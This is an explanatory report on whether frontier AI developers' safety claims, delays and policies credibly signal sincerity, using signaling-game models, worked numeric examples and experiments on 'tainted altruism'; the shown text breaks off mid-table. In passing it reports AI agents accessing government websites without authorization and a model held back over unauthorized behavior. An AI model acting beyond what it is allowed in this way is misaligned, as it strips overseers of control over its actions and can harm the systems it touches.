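# How the rewards of a safety reputation affect the credibility of AI developers' safety claims

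## What is safety branding, and when does a safety claim tell outsiders anything?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These models carry serious risks, because someone could use one to launch a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, or the developer could lose control of it. Safety branding is everything a developer says or visibly does that presents it as more careful about such risks than its rivals. A reputation for care can help a company hire, sell, raise money and get governments to listen. The company can benefit from this reputation whether or not it deserves it, so it is hard for outsiders to know what to conclude from a display of care.

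Outsiders rely on such displays because they cannot see the care itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well the developer can look inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. All of this happens inside the company. A customer can try the finished product, but that reveals little about the tests it failed during development. A recruit sees the inside only after taking the job, and an official who asks questions has to rely on the company's answers. OpenAI itself disclosed that some of its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had accessed government websites without authorization, as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. Amodei wants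 lawmakers to require outside evaluators with employee-like access at AI companies, which would have little point if outsiders could already see this work. Anthropic has begun working with some outside evaluators.

### Examples of safety branding

The most formal kind is a published safety policy. In 2023 Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would want in place as its models reached certain capability levels, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published their own frameworks. Companies keep adding to these commitments. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a trial of a 14-day wait before a significantly more powerful model could help build its successor. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, pointed out that this is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei was suggesting as a general rule.

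A company's name can also serve as safety branding. In 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and two partners launched a company called Safe Superintelligence (superintelligence is AI far beyond human ability). The company describes its goal as "our mission, our name, and our entire product roadmap", and promises a business model that keeps safety "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Hetzner (2024) noted that it was unclear at the launch how the founders meant to cover its costs. Eight months later the company had no product ready for market, and Fortune (2025) could report little about it beyond its stated aim.

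When a developer announces a delay, several audiences hear it at once. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorized behavior. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. It also reached readers far from the industry through the entertainment news site TheWrap, which published Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

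In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He acknowledged that the company's earlier warnings had brought accusations of hype and of regulatory capture (getting governments to write rules that favor the company). Journalists had come to expect such accusations. When Amodei asked for mandatory testing in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would call the frightening scenarios a marketing ploy.

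### Sincere and insincere developers

Both the accusation and the defense depend on something outsiders can't see: whether a developer would make real sacrifices for safety even if nobody rewarded it. This report calls a developer sincere if it would and insincere if it would not. Outsiders want to know which it is because a sincere developer is more likely to stay careful when doing so requires sacrifices and nobody is watching.

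Real companies have many members, who disagree. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment and security work in 2026 and was moving more than 100 others. Over the same months, Nolan reported, several prominent safety researchers broke with the company, and a former employee who had resigned over safety addressed a protest outside its headquarters. "Sincere" therefore has to refer to what the organization ends up doing after such disagreements, and whether a company is sincere may change as people join and leave.

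Pursuing the rewards of a safety reputation does not prove that a developer is insincere, since a sincere developer might pursue them to get its rivals to adopt responsible practices. Amodei describes a deliberate strategy of this kind, the "Race to the Top". When a recruit picks Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. He also concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead accelerates the field. The definition of safety branding depends on what a company would do if the rewards vanished, which nobody can test.

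Two kinds of developer are enough to show how a safety claim can carry information. The same logic extends to developers with many degrees of sincerity, since the general theory surveyed in *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) allows for any number of types.

### Spence's model of the job market

The standard account of how an act can reveal a hidden quality comes from the economist Michael Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*. An employer cannot observe how productive an applicant will be, so hiring resembles buying a lottery ticket. The employer does observe various facts about the applicant. Some of these, such as age, the applicant cannot change, and Spence calls them indices. Others, such as education, the applicant can acquire at a cost, and these are signals. (For an AI developer, past conduct is an index and a new safety policy is a signal.)

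In Spence's example, low-productivity workers are worth 1 to the employer and high-productivity workers are worth 2. Education doesn't raise anyone's productivity, but *y* units of it cost a low-productivity worker *y* and a high-productivity worker only *y*/2, counting effort and time as well as money.

Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least *T* units of education is highly productive and that everyone else is not. It offers a wage of 2 to applicants who reach *T* and 1 to the rest. Education short of *T* or beyond it doesn't raise the wage, so each applicant chooses between *T* and none. A low-productivity worker chooses none if 2 − *T* is less than 1, so *T* must exceed 1. A high-productivity worker chooses *T* if 2 − *T*/2 is more than 1, so *T* must be below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups. At 1.5, the low-productivity worker would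 net only 0.5 by studying and so takes the wage of 1, while the high-productivity worker nets 1.25 and studies. The employer then sees how the people it hired perform, which confirms its belief.

Economists call this outcome separating, because only one kind of person sends the signal. In a pooling outcome both kinds send it, so observers learn nothing from it. Spence shows that pooling can happen even when the costs differ. In his example, half the workers are of each kind, and the employer regards anyone without the required education as unproductive and anyone with it as a random draw, worth 1.5 on average. If the requirement is as low as 0.4 units, everybody meets it, because skipping it would lose them more in wages than it would save. The requirement persists even though the employer learns nothing from it. If every developer publishes a safety policy because the lack of one would look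 bad, outsiders may likewise learn nothing from it.

To avoid this, Spence requires that the signal cost less for the people the employer wants. If education costs both groups the same, it can't help the employer tell them apart, however expensive it is. A difference in cost is not sufficient, though, as the 0.4-unit requirement shows.

Spence limited his model to job seekers who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signaling. Frontier AI developers are few and prominent, and they make safety claims year after year, so fear of exposure might keep them honest even when a claim takes little money or effort to make. But they can be exposed only if somebody learns the truth. Spence's employer soon finds out who can do the job, whereas a careless developer may go years without an accident and a careful one may have an accident through bad luck. The audience for safety claims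 therefore gets little of the feedback that corrects the employer, and can stay wrong about a company for a long time.

### When words alone inform

Much safety branding consists of words, and a company can name itself after safety or warn of catastrophe at almost no expense. Game theorists call a message cheap talk when it costs the same, usually nothing, whether or not it is true. Such messages can still be informative when the speaker has no reason to lie. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of an applicant, Sally, and an employer, Rayco, which has one demanding job and one easy job to fill. If Sally would be bored in the easy job with high ability and miserable in the demanding job with low ability, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and Rayco can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and Rayco cannot easily monitor performance, Sally wants that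 job whatever her ability. She will claim high ability either way, so Rayco learns nothing from her claim.

A developer that tells customers it is careful is in Sally's second situation, because sincere and insincere developers both want customers to think they are sincere. Sobel gives the general result that cheap talk cannot change what the audience does when every type of sender ranks the audience's possible responses in the same order.

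When a speaker's and a listener's interests only partly conflict, talk can still convey rough information. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, found that an informed sender whose interests differ from the listener's in effect reports only a broad category. Farrell and Rabin explain why more precise claims aren't credible. If the listener discounted every claim by a fixed amount, the speaker would add that amount back. But when there are only a few broad categories, moving up to the next one may be too large an exaggeration to be worth making. A developer that wants slightly lighter rules than an official does, but also wants to avoid a disaster, might be able to say credibly whether a model is high-risk or low-risk, but not exactly how risky it is. Sobel also describes work in which a speaker can credibly rank two quantities but not state the size of either,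 so a developer's statement that its model is more dangerous in cyberattacks than in biology may deserve more trust than its statement that the model is safe.

Hiring is another exception. An insincere developer may not want recruits who will resign publicly the first time it cuts corners on safety. If so, it has a reason not to advertise for them, and a plain statement that safety staff can stop a release becomes informative, even though a sincere developer gives up nothing by making it. This holds only if the insincere developer expects such people to cause more trouble than their skills are worth.

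Many safety claims are promises about future conduct, and Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for such promises. A message is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the listener's belief in it would give the speaker a reason to carry it out. A developer's public offer to slow down if its rivals do the same may not pass the first test, because a developer that meant to race ahead would also like its rivals to slow down. The offer could still be sincere, and Farrell and Rabin note that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should, but outsiders cannot tell from the offer alone whether the developer intends to keep it.

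A developer cannot easily demonstrate that it would still be careful if care were no longer rewarded. It has no equivalent of the performance in Sobel's example of a verifiable claim, in which a pianist shows skill by playing.

### A worked example

Spence's reasoning can be applied to safety claims using a few invented numbers. Suppose that half of all developers are sincere, and that customers, recruits and officials know this but cannot tell which half. Suppose also that a developer gains 6 units of benefit if this audience is certain it is sincere, and that the benefit is proportional to the audience's confidence. The developer then gains 3 units if the audience thinks there is a 50% chance it is sincere, and nothing if the audience is certain it is insincere.

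Suppose the claim is a substantive commitment, such as holding back every new model until it has passed a long series of safety tests. A sincere developer loses only 2 by making the claim, because it would have done most of this anyway. An insincere developer loses 9, because it has to give up releases it was counting on.

| | Sincere developer | Insincere developer |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the audience's full confidence | 6 | 6 |
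| Cost of the claim | 2 | 9 |
| Gain from making the claim | 4 | −3 |

If the audience treats the claim as proof of sincerity and silence as proof of insincerity, the sincere developer gains 4 by claiming and the insincere one would lose 3. In this separating outcome, only sincere developers make the claim, so the audience is right to trust it.

The intuitive criterion, a line of reasoning from game theory, rules out the outcome in which every developer stays silent. In that outcome, the audience would see a 50% chance that any given developer is sincere, a belief worth 3 to the developer. A sincere developer could do better by making the safety claim, with a gain of 4, if the audience believed it. The audience has good reason to believe it, because an insincere developer could never do better than −3 by making the claim, whatever the audience thought.

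If sincere and insincere developers value the audience's confidence equally, a claim can separate them only if its net cost is lower for sincere developers. This is the sorting condition. Net cost means the cost minus whatever the claim brings in regardless of what the audience concludes about sincerity. The claim in this example brings in nothing of that kind, so the net costs are simply 2 for sincere developers and 9 for insincere ones. If the cost were the same for both, the claim would not separate them, however high the cost. At a cost of 5, if the audience took the claim as proof, each kind would gain 1 by making it, so both would make it and it would prove nothing. At a cost of 9, neither would make it. Full separation also requires the value of confidence, 6, to lie between the two net costs. With costs of 2 and 4, the sorting condition holds, but an insincere developer would still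 gain 2 by copying the claim.

Delaying a model for safety is evidence of a company's sincerity only if the delay would have hurt an insincere company more. The size of the sacrifice also matters, but commentators often consider nothing else. Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, and Amodei called this very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In a comment on StanislavKrym's (2026) LessWrong post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, RogerDearnaley counted the delay as one of several sacrifices. An insincere company may well have lost more by it. Both kinds of company lose six weeks of progress, but a sincere one values a more secure and better-behaved model for its own sake, which makes up for part of the loss. Outsiders cannot observe how large that part is.

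Anthropic may also have gained from the announcement. Its shares rose roughly 7% when the market next opened, according to Nolan, though one morning's trading is weak evidence, especially as rumors of an encryption breakthrough at the company had been circulating all weekend. In the worked example, however, the claim itself only costs money, and every gain depends on whether the audience believes the developer is sincere. Spence warned that if education were productive enough relative to its cost, everyone would invest heavily in it and it might stop working as a signal. What can outsiders learn from a safety claim that pays for itself?

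## What happens to the information in a safety claim when making it is rewarded?

A safety claim that benefits the developer making it can still be good evidence of sincerity, as long as an insincere developer would not also have benefited from making it. Whether an insincere developer would have benefited depends on what the audience rewards. A developer's reputational return (the private gain it gets from its safety branding) has two parts. The belief-dependent return rises with the audience's confidence that the developer is sincere. The unconditional return goes to any developer that makes the claim, whatever the audience concludes about its sincerity.

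### Two kinds of return

A researcher might accept a lower salary to work for a developer that they believe would hold back a dangerous model. The developer gets a skilled employee for less, but only as long as the researcher keeps believing this.

Suppose a company buys AI only from vendors with a published safety policy, and its purchasing officer checks only that the document exists. The vendor's return from publishing a policy is unconditional, because the vendor still gets the contract even if the officer privately thinks the policy is just for show.

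The US government has become a buyer of roughly this kind. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing rules for federal agencies, gave them until March 11, 2026 to add new requirements to their policies for buying language models. The requirements concern bias, not safety, but some of the paperwork overlaps. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy and for documents summarizing a model's training, identified risks and mitigations. A vendor that has these ready is better placed to bid, whether or not officials think it meant what it wrote. But an official who reads the risk summary might also trust the vendor more, so even this return is not purely unconditional.

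Most rewards are mixed in this way. One way to separate the two parts is to ask how much of the reward the developer would keep if the audience learned that it was insincere. The researcher would probably leave, but the purchasing officer would still have the document on file.

### Adding a reward to the worked example

In the worked example, half of all developers are sincere, the audience's full confidence is worth 6 to a developer, and the claim costs a sincere developer 2 and an insincere one 9. Suppose the claim also brings both types the same unconditional return, *a*. The net costs become 2 − *a* and 9 − *a*.

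If only sincere developers make the claim, the audience is certain that anyone making it is sincere. An insincere developer that copied the claim would gain *a* plus 6 from the audience's confidence, but lose 9, so it would benefit only if *a* were more than 3. As long as *a* is 3 or less, the claim still separates sincere developers from insincere ones.

This includes cases where the claim is profitable even if nobody believes it. If *a* is 2.5, a sincere developer spends 2 and receives 2.5. The claim still proves sincerity, because an insincere developer would lose 0.5 by copying it even if the copy fooled everyone. So to show that a safety measure is uninformative, a critic would have to show not only that the company made money from it, but that a careless company would have too.

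Once *a* passes 3, some insincere developers make the claim too. Each one makes the audience less confident in everyone who makes it, which shrinks the belief-dependent return. Insincere developers stop joining when the next one would gain nothing from the claim. If *p* is the chance that a developer making the claim is sincere, this happens when 6*p* + *a* = 9, or *p* = (9 − *a*)/6. At *a* = 4, *p* is 5/6, so there is one insincere claimant for every five sincere ones. Since the two kinds of developer are equally common and all the sincere ones make the claim, one in five insincere developers makes it.

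At *a* = 6 the formula gives *p* = 1/2, the same probability the audience assigned before it heard any claim. Every insincere developer now makes the claim. Each gets 3 from the audience's belief and 6 from the unconditional return, which together equal its cost of 9. At higher values of *a*, they all still make the claim, and their return exceeds the cost.

| Unconditional return, *a* | Insincere developers making the claim | Chance that a claimant is sincere |
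|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | None | 1 |
| 4 | 1 in 5 | 5/6 |
| 5 | 1 in 2 | 2/3 |
| 6 or more | All | 1/2 |

Between 3 and 6, every sincere developer makes the claim, so silence still proves insincerity even though the claim no longer proves sincerity. From 6 upward, every developer makes the claim, so the audience never observes silence. It would still have reason to distrust a developer that stayed silent, because a sincere developer earns at least 7 by making the claim (3 + 6 − 2) and would get at most 6 from silence, even if silence convinced everyone that it was sincere.

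*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) finds a similar middle range in a different setting, where AI tools make it easier for less able people to imitate the work of more able ones. Sometimes everyone produces the same work. When imitation is too hard for that, some of the less able can still imitate, because having few imitators keeps the audience's opinion of the work high enough to justify the effort.

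The belief-dependent return can also attract insincere developers, but it shrinks as they join because buyers become less confident in the claim. Suppose there is no unconditional return and the value of full confidence rises above 6. The claim still separates sincere from insincere developers until that value reaches 9. Every insincere developer joins only when it reaches 18, because each developer then collects only half of it. An unconditional return does not shrink as insincere developers join, so a rise from 3 to 6 is enough to take the claim from fully informative to worthless. Each unit of return therefore does more damage when it comes from buyers who only check for a document than when it comes from buyers who try to judge whether the developer means it.

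An unconditional return that is equal for both kinds of developer, however large, cannot produce a reversed signal, a claim that insincere developers make more often than sincere ones. It adds the same sum to both sides, so a sincere developer still gains 7 more from the claim than an insincere one, whatever the audience believes. If even one insincere developer finds the claim worth making, every sincere developer does too. At worst, every developer makes the claim and the audience is back at 50%.

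### How a reward hides the motive

In the worked example, developers differ in only one hidden way. In Bénabou and Tirole's model of good deeds such as volunteering and giving blood (*Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, 2006), people differ in two hidden ways: how much they care about the cause and how much they care about money. They also want others to think they are generous and not greedy.

Observers can see how much someone contributes, but they have to infer why. If nobody is paid to contribute and everyone cares equally about their image, a large contribution can only come from caring about the cause. Payment also attracts people who want the money. Observers then see only the combined effect of the two motives and cannot tell how much of a contribution is due to each.

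In the model's simplest version, where generosity and greed are unrelated, observers attribute to generosity a fraction 1/(1 + *y*²*θ*²) of any above-average contribution. *y* is the payment per unit contributed, and *θ* measures how widely people vary in greed compared with generosity. If they vary equally in both (*θ* = 1), observers credit generosity with all of it when there is no payment, half when *y* is 1 and a fifth when *y* is 2. The fraction keeps falling as the payment rises but stays above zero, so here too the reward weakens the signal without reversing it.

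Paying people for a good deed can make them less likely to do it, because the payment makes the deed reflect less well on them. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson, who asked 238 people to join a blood-donor program. Without payment, 52% of the women agreed. When offered about $7, only 30% did, but when they could pass the money on to a cancer charity, 53% did. The men's rates were 28%, 37% and 33%, and the payment made no statistically significant difference to them. Bénabou and Tirole's explanation is that women had more reason to want to appear compassionate, to others or to themselves. The worked example omits this possibility, since its sincere developers always gain by making the claim. A real developer that made a costly commitment partly for the recognition might drop it if everyone came to see it as a sales tactic.

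Publicity has a similar drawback. If some people care about their image more than others do, observers suspect that a widely seen good deed was done for show. In the model, once a deed is very visible, its visibility must increase about eightfold to double the incentive that publicity creates.

The model also helps explain why people keep making a gesture that no longer impresses anyone. Suppose generosity is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the most generous people are the ones who contribute. If half of the population contributes, the contributors' average generosity is 0.75 and the rest average 0.25. If nine in ten contribute, the contributors average 0.55, barely above the overall average, but the rest average 0.05. The gap is 0.5 in both cases, so the pressure to contribute is the same. By this logic, a developer may feel as much pressure to publish a safety policy when nearly all its rivals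 have one as when half of them do.

Bénabou and Tirole describe what they call signal reversal. When a good deed starts making money instead of costing it, taking part becomes a sign of greed, when before it was a sign that someone was not greedy. This is consistent with the result for equal rewards, because in their model a greedier person values the same payment more.

### Do audiences discount profitable virtue?

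So far the audience has understood the incentives and adjusted its confidence to match. At *a* = 4, this skepticism deters four out of five insincere developers from making the claim. If the audience instead ignored the reward and trusted every claim completely, an insincere developer would gain 6 + 4 − 9 = 1 by making the claim, so all insincere developers would make it.

One experiment tested whether people expect to lose credit for a good deed when they are paid for it. To raise money for a charity, 161 Princeton undergraduates repeatedly pressed two keys on a keyboard for up to five minutes. Some worked anonymously, while others knew they would have to tell the room which charity they had worked for, how much they had raised and whether they had earned anything themselves. Some also had a chance of receiving as much as they raised.

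Unpaid students pressed an average of 822 pairs of keys in public and 548 in private for a charity they thought their fellow students approved of. Payment raised the private average to 740, but the public average fell to 702, a statistically insignificant drop. The students in public had not reached their physical limit, since another group with strong cash incentives averaged 1,290. The most likely explanation is that the money gave them a reason to press more but reduced the credit they could expect. The experiment did not measure what the people listening to the students thought.

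*Tainted Altruism* (Newman and Cain, 2014) reports four experiments on the audience's opinion. The one closest to corporate safety claims used a real campaign in which the clothing company Gap gave half the profits from certain products to fight diseases such as HIV/AIDS. The 206 participants rated the company on scales from 1 to 9. Those who read only about the donation gave it 7.12 for morality, compared with 5.86 from those who read nothing about charity. Mentioning that Gap kept the other half lowered the rating to 5.93, removing nearly all the moral credit. A reminder that Gap didn't have to donate anything raised it to 6.91.

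Readers told that a company gives away half its profits could work out that it keeps the other half, but they discounted the good deed only when an extra sentence pointed this out. AI developers' safety announcements seldom list the sales and recruits they are expected to bring, so audiences may give the announcements more credit than they would if they considered those rewards.

In other experiments, people judged doing good for personal gain more harshly than plain self-interest. Newman and Cain told participants about a man who volunteered at a woman's workplace only to win her affection. They rated his morality 4.75 if she worked at a homeless shelter and 5.62 if she worked at a coffee shop. Participants who read both versions rated him about the same in each, which suggests that they did not endorse the harsher judgment on reflection. In another experiment, participants choosing a fundraiser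 for a charity gave up an average of about $173,000 in donations to avoid one who took a share of the proceeds, while those raising money for a corporation gave up about $59,000. Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *The tainted altruism effect*, repeated this experiment and one other with 501 people and confirmed the findings.

Participants in the volunteering story already knew that the man was selfish, so they could judge his character without inferring it from what he did. Their judgments therefore do not show that people treat rewarded virtue as a reversed signal. The audience for a safety claim has a harder task because it has to infer the motive.

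People seem to object in large part to concealment. Hafenbrädl (2026), in *Social Rewards Protection Theory*, argues that people reserve praise and trust for good deeds that involve sacrifice, and regard anyone who gets that praise and trust without sacrifice as a cheat. In one of six experiments, a drug company's owner asked investors for loans. Participants rated her morality 6.32 if she talked about giving the drug free to poor people but left out the profit she expected, and 7.99 if she mentioned both. They rated an owner with no charitable plan 7.45.

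Hafenbrädl also tested trust with real money. Each participant had 30 cents and could send some of it to a partner. The amount sent would triple, and the partner would decide how much to give back. Participants first chose an amount knowing nothing about the partner, then chose again after learning whether the partner had given to charity. If the partner had donated only after being offered a bonus, and then announced the donation without mentioning the bonus, participants cut the amount by an average of 5.61 cents. If the partner admitted to the bonus, they cut it by 2.55 cents. If the partner had refused to donate, they cut it by 4.63 cents, which was not significantly different from the cut for hiding the bonus.

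A developer that openly says its safety work is good for business may therefore keep more goodwill than one that hides this. Amodei has been open about Anthropic's strategy of competing on responsible practices. But an insincere developer can be just as open, so candor about the reward doesn't show whether a developer is sincere. These experiments also don't show whether audiences discount safety claims by the right amount. They measured moral ratings and small transfers of money, which can't be converted into the 5/6 confidence warranted in the worked example at *a* = 4.

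### How a rewarded signal loses its meaning

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applies signaling theory to AI developers. "Beneficence signaling" covers all the ways developers convey that their technology and methods are good for society, including safety branding and claims about fairness and ethics. These signals need not be deliberate, because outsiders may learn something from anything they can observe about a company, including what it chooses not to say.

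Rosenstock asks how easily a company could fake each signal, meaning send it convincingly without doing what it is supposed to indicate. Some animal signals are hard to fake. A gazelle that leaps high into the air when it sees a predator shows that it would be hard to catch, and a slow gazelle can't do the same. The bright colors that poisonous frogs use to warn predators are easier to fake, because harmless frogs can have them too. When a signal is easy to fake, a cost can keep it honest if honest senders can bear it. Rosenstock treats cost and difficulty of faking as two descriptions of the same thing, since both make the signal less attractive to senders who don't deserve it. The insincere developer's cost of 9 in the worked example could be described either way.

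Cheap safety signals don't require an AI developer to change its behavior much, while expensive ones may leave it unable to compete. A reward that developers receive whether or not they are sincere helps sincere ones afford an expensive signal, but it also helps insincere ones afford it. Past a certain point, the help to insincere developers matters more.

A signal can be uninformative even when nobody lies. The people who write a company's ethical principles may be sincere, but if nothing inside the company or its market makes it follow them, the principles are useless for predicting what it will do. A company can also mislead with true statements, for instance by publishing a test its model did well on and omitting a related one it did badly on.

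Rosenstock uses Goodhart's law to explain how signals lose their meaning: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." An observable fact becomes a popular measure because it tends to accompany something people care about. If people then reward the fact, and it can be produced without the thing they care about, others will produce the fact alone. Rosenstock's example is a colonial bounty on dead cobras, which was meant to reduce the number of cobras but encouraged people to breed them. A buyer that rewards developers for having a safety policy similarly gives them an incentive to produce the policy without the safety it is supposed to indicate.

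Rosenstock writes that erosion begins as soon as such a reward appears. In the worked example it begins only at *a* = 3, because every insincere developer faces the same cost of 9. Real companies' costs would differ. An insincere developer that could make the claim at a cost of 6.5 would do so as soon as *a* passed 0.5. The more these costs vary, the closer the example comes to Rosenstock's version, in which even a small reward leads some insincere developer to make the claim.

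Wording affects how quickly a rewarded safety claim loses information. Rosenstock points out that a seller who labels two kilograms of rice as five will get caught, and buyers will blame the seller and go on trusting kilograms. Sellers can shrink a vaguer unit, such as a bushel, a little at a time, then shrink it again once buyers have adjusted. "Rigorous safety testing" can likewise come to mean less and less testing. A company that promises to wait 14 days before using a new model can't shorten the wait without breaking its promise, though it can still choose which models the promise covers.

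## When would a safety claim be cheaper for an insincere developer than for a sincere one?

If a safety claim costs a sincere developer less than an insincere one, rewarding both equally can't make the claim a sign of insincerity. That can happen only if the claim costs the insincere developer less, which may be the case when outsiders hear a promise but can't see whether the developer keeps it.

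In the first worked example, a commitment to test every new model before release cost an insincere developer 9. This assumed that people would notice if it skipped the tests. If nobody would notice, an insincere developer can make the commitment, skip the tests and release its models on schedule, so only the sincere developer pays for testing.

### The argument for a reversal

A sincere developer intends to keep its promises, so it has to consider the cost of keeping one before making it. An insincere developer considers only the cost of writing the promise and the expected loss from getting caught, which is the chance of exposure multiplied by the loss that exposure would bring. The writing has become very cheap. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026), a paper about companies that exaggerate their AI abilities, points out that with generative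 AI a sophisticated account of a company's technology costs nearly the same whether or not it is true. By Spence's reasoning, equal costs lead to pooling, where honest and dishonest companies make the same claims. A promise costs the honest company more than the dishonest one, because the honest company also has to carry it out.

Candor exposes a sincere developer to legal and competitive harm that a competitor avoids by saying little. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) calls disclosure "a double-edged sword". A company that documents its systems' limitations shows regulators, plaintiffs and competitors its weaknesses, and a risk that it wrote down but did not fix can do it more harm than one it never acknowledged. Rivals do use a company's candor against it. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic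 announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and OpenAI's chief executive described the presentation as "fear-based marketing".

Comparing a candid developer with a silent one doesn't show that insincere developers have an advantage, because a careless developer that disclosed everything would have more to confess than a careful one. Full disclosure would therefore hurt it more, as Spence's model requires. To gain the advantage, the careless developer needs a less damaging way to look candid, such as the selective publication that Rosenstock described. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of markets in which buyers can't judge AI systems well, notes that suppliers can be selective in their model cards (published summaries of a model's abilities and limits). If readers can't tell a selective card from a complete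 one, candor hurts the careful developer and earns it no extra credit.

A developer with more to hide may gain more from looking careful. Suppose officials inspect only those developers that have no published safety policy. An inspection would harm a careless developer much more than a careful one, so publishing a policy would be worth more to the careless developer. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) similarly argues that as more people use AI, companies have an incentive to maximize the cues that make them look trustworthy.

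### A worked example of a reversed signal

Suppose keeping a safety promise costs a sincere developer 9. An insincere developer would break it and face a 5% chance of exposure, with lawsuits and fines costing 20, so the promise costs it 1 on average. Making the promise earns either kind of developer an unconditional 8, for example from buyers who require a written safety policy and never check it. As before, half of all developers are sincere, and the full confidence of other audiences, such as researchers choosing an employer, is worth 6 to a developer.

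The net cost of the promise is then 1 for a sincere developer and −7 for an insincere one, which reverses the sorting condition. Suppose researchers believe that only insincere developers make the promise.

| | Sincere developer | Insincere developer |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the promise, and researchers conclude it is insincere | 8 − 9 = −1 | 8 − 1 = 7 |
| Stays silent, and researchers conclude it is sincere | 6 | 6 |

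If researchers expect only insincere developers to make the promise, a sincere developer does better by staying silent and an insincere one does better by making it. The researchers' expectation is then correct and nobody has a reason to change, so this is an equilibrium. In it, a researcher who hears the promise should trust the developer less.

Buyers keep paying 8 for a promise that researchers know is empty because the buyers' rules require only that a document exist. The example works only because the people who pay the unconditional return and the people who judge sincerity are different, or at least don't act on the same information.

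### The intuitive criterion

With the same numbers, there is also a pooling equilibrium, in which every developer makes the promise. Researchers then learn nothing from it and remain 50% confident that a developer is sincere, which is worth 3 to each developer. A sincere developer nets 8 + 3 − 9 = 2 and an insincere one 8 + 3 − 1 = 10. If researchers would take silence as proof of insincerity, a silent developer would get 0, so both kinds do better by making the promise.

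It depends, however, on what researchers would think of a silent developer. They never meet one in this outcome, so experience can't correct their belief, and we have to judge whether it is reasonable. In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed a test for such beliefs in 1987, the intuitive criterion, which ruled out universal silence in the first worked example. The audience considers an act that nobody performs in the current outcome. For each type of sender, it asks whether that type could do better by performing the act than it does now, even if the audience drew the most flattering conclusion. If not, the audience should rule out that type when it sees the act. The outcome fails the test if some other type would want to perform the act once the audience reasons this way.

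Here the act is falling silent, and the most flattering conclusion would be worth 6. An insincere developer already gets 10, so it could never gain by silence. A sincere developer gets 2 and could gain 4. Researchers who came across a silent developer should therefore conclude that it was sincere, and once they would, sincere developers stop making the promise. Pooling fails the test and only the reversed outcome is left. (There are no others, since an insincere developer gets at least 7 from the promise and at most 6 from silence, and so always makes it.)

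Real audiences may not reason this way, because they would have to give a developer credit for saying nothing about safety. Many people would assume that a silent company had not thought about safety at all. An older theory supports their suspicion. According to *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that rational consumers assume the worst about a product whose maker discloses nothing, which pushes makers to disclose. Food labels fit this pattern fairly well. *When Life Gives You AI* reports that makers of healthier foods tend to disclose nutrition facts voluntarily and makers of less healthy ones often don't.

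Silence about a product looks bad when good companies could easily prove their claims. Biscuit makers can prove how much fat their biscuits contain, because a laboratory can measure it and a maker that printed a false figure would soon be in trouble. A developer that can only promise to be careful has no such proof to withhold, so its silence is weaker grounds for suspicion, though it is not evidence of sincerity. To learn whether silent developers tend to be sincere, researchers would need long experience with both sincere and insincere developers, and there are too few frontier developers to provide much of it.

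### How large the reward must be

If every insincere developer makes the promise and every sincere one stays silent, making the promise reveals insincerity. An insincere developer will still make it only if its unconditional return minus its cost is at least the full value of being thought sincere. In the example, 8 − 1 = 7, which is more than 6. A sincere developer will stay silent only if its own unconditional return minus its cost is no more than 6. With a cost of 1 for the insincere developer and 9 for the sincere one, both conditions hold when the return is between 7 and 15.

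A safety claim is cheaper for an insincere developer only if the developer earns more from people who don't care whether it is sincere than it could earn from all the people who do. This condition is hard to meet, and it can't be met if most of the value of a safety reputation comes from the trust of recruits, customers and officials who make some effort to judge a company.

Developers with more to hide may gain more from looking careful, but where a promise has become a mark of insincerity, that gives them more reason to stay silent. If being thought sincere were worth 8 to an insincere developer instead of 6, it would get 7 from the promise and 8 from silence, so it would keep quiet. Having more to hide strengthens the case for a full reversal only when the extra gain doesn't depend on being thought sincere, as when officials skip the inspection of any company that has a policy on file.

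A greater risk of exposure undoes the reversal in stages. With the return fixed at 8 and the loss from exposure at 20, the full reversal lasts until the chance of exposure reaches 10%, which brings the insincere developer's cost to 2. Above 10%, insincere developers start to join the silent ones, and they continue until silence is no more profitable for them than the promise.

| Chance of exposure | Cost of the promise to an insincere developer | Insincere developers making it | Chance that a silent developer is sincere |
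|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 2 or less | All | 1 |
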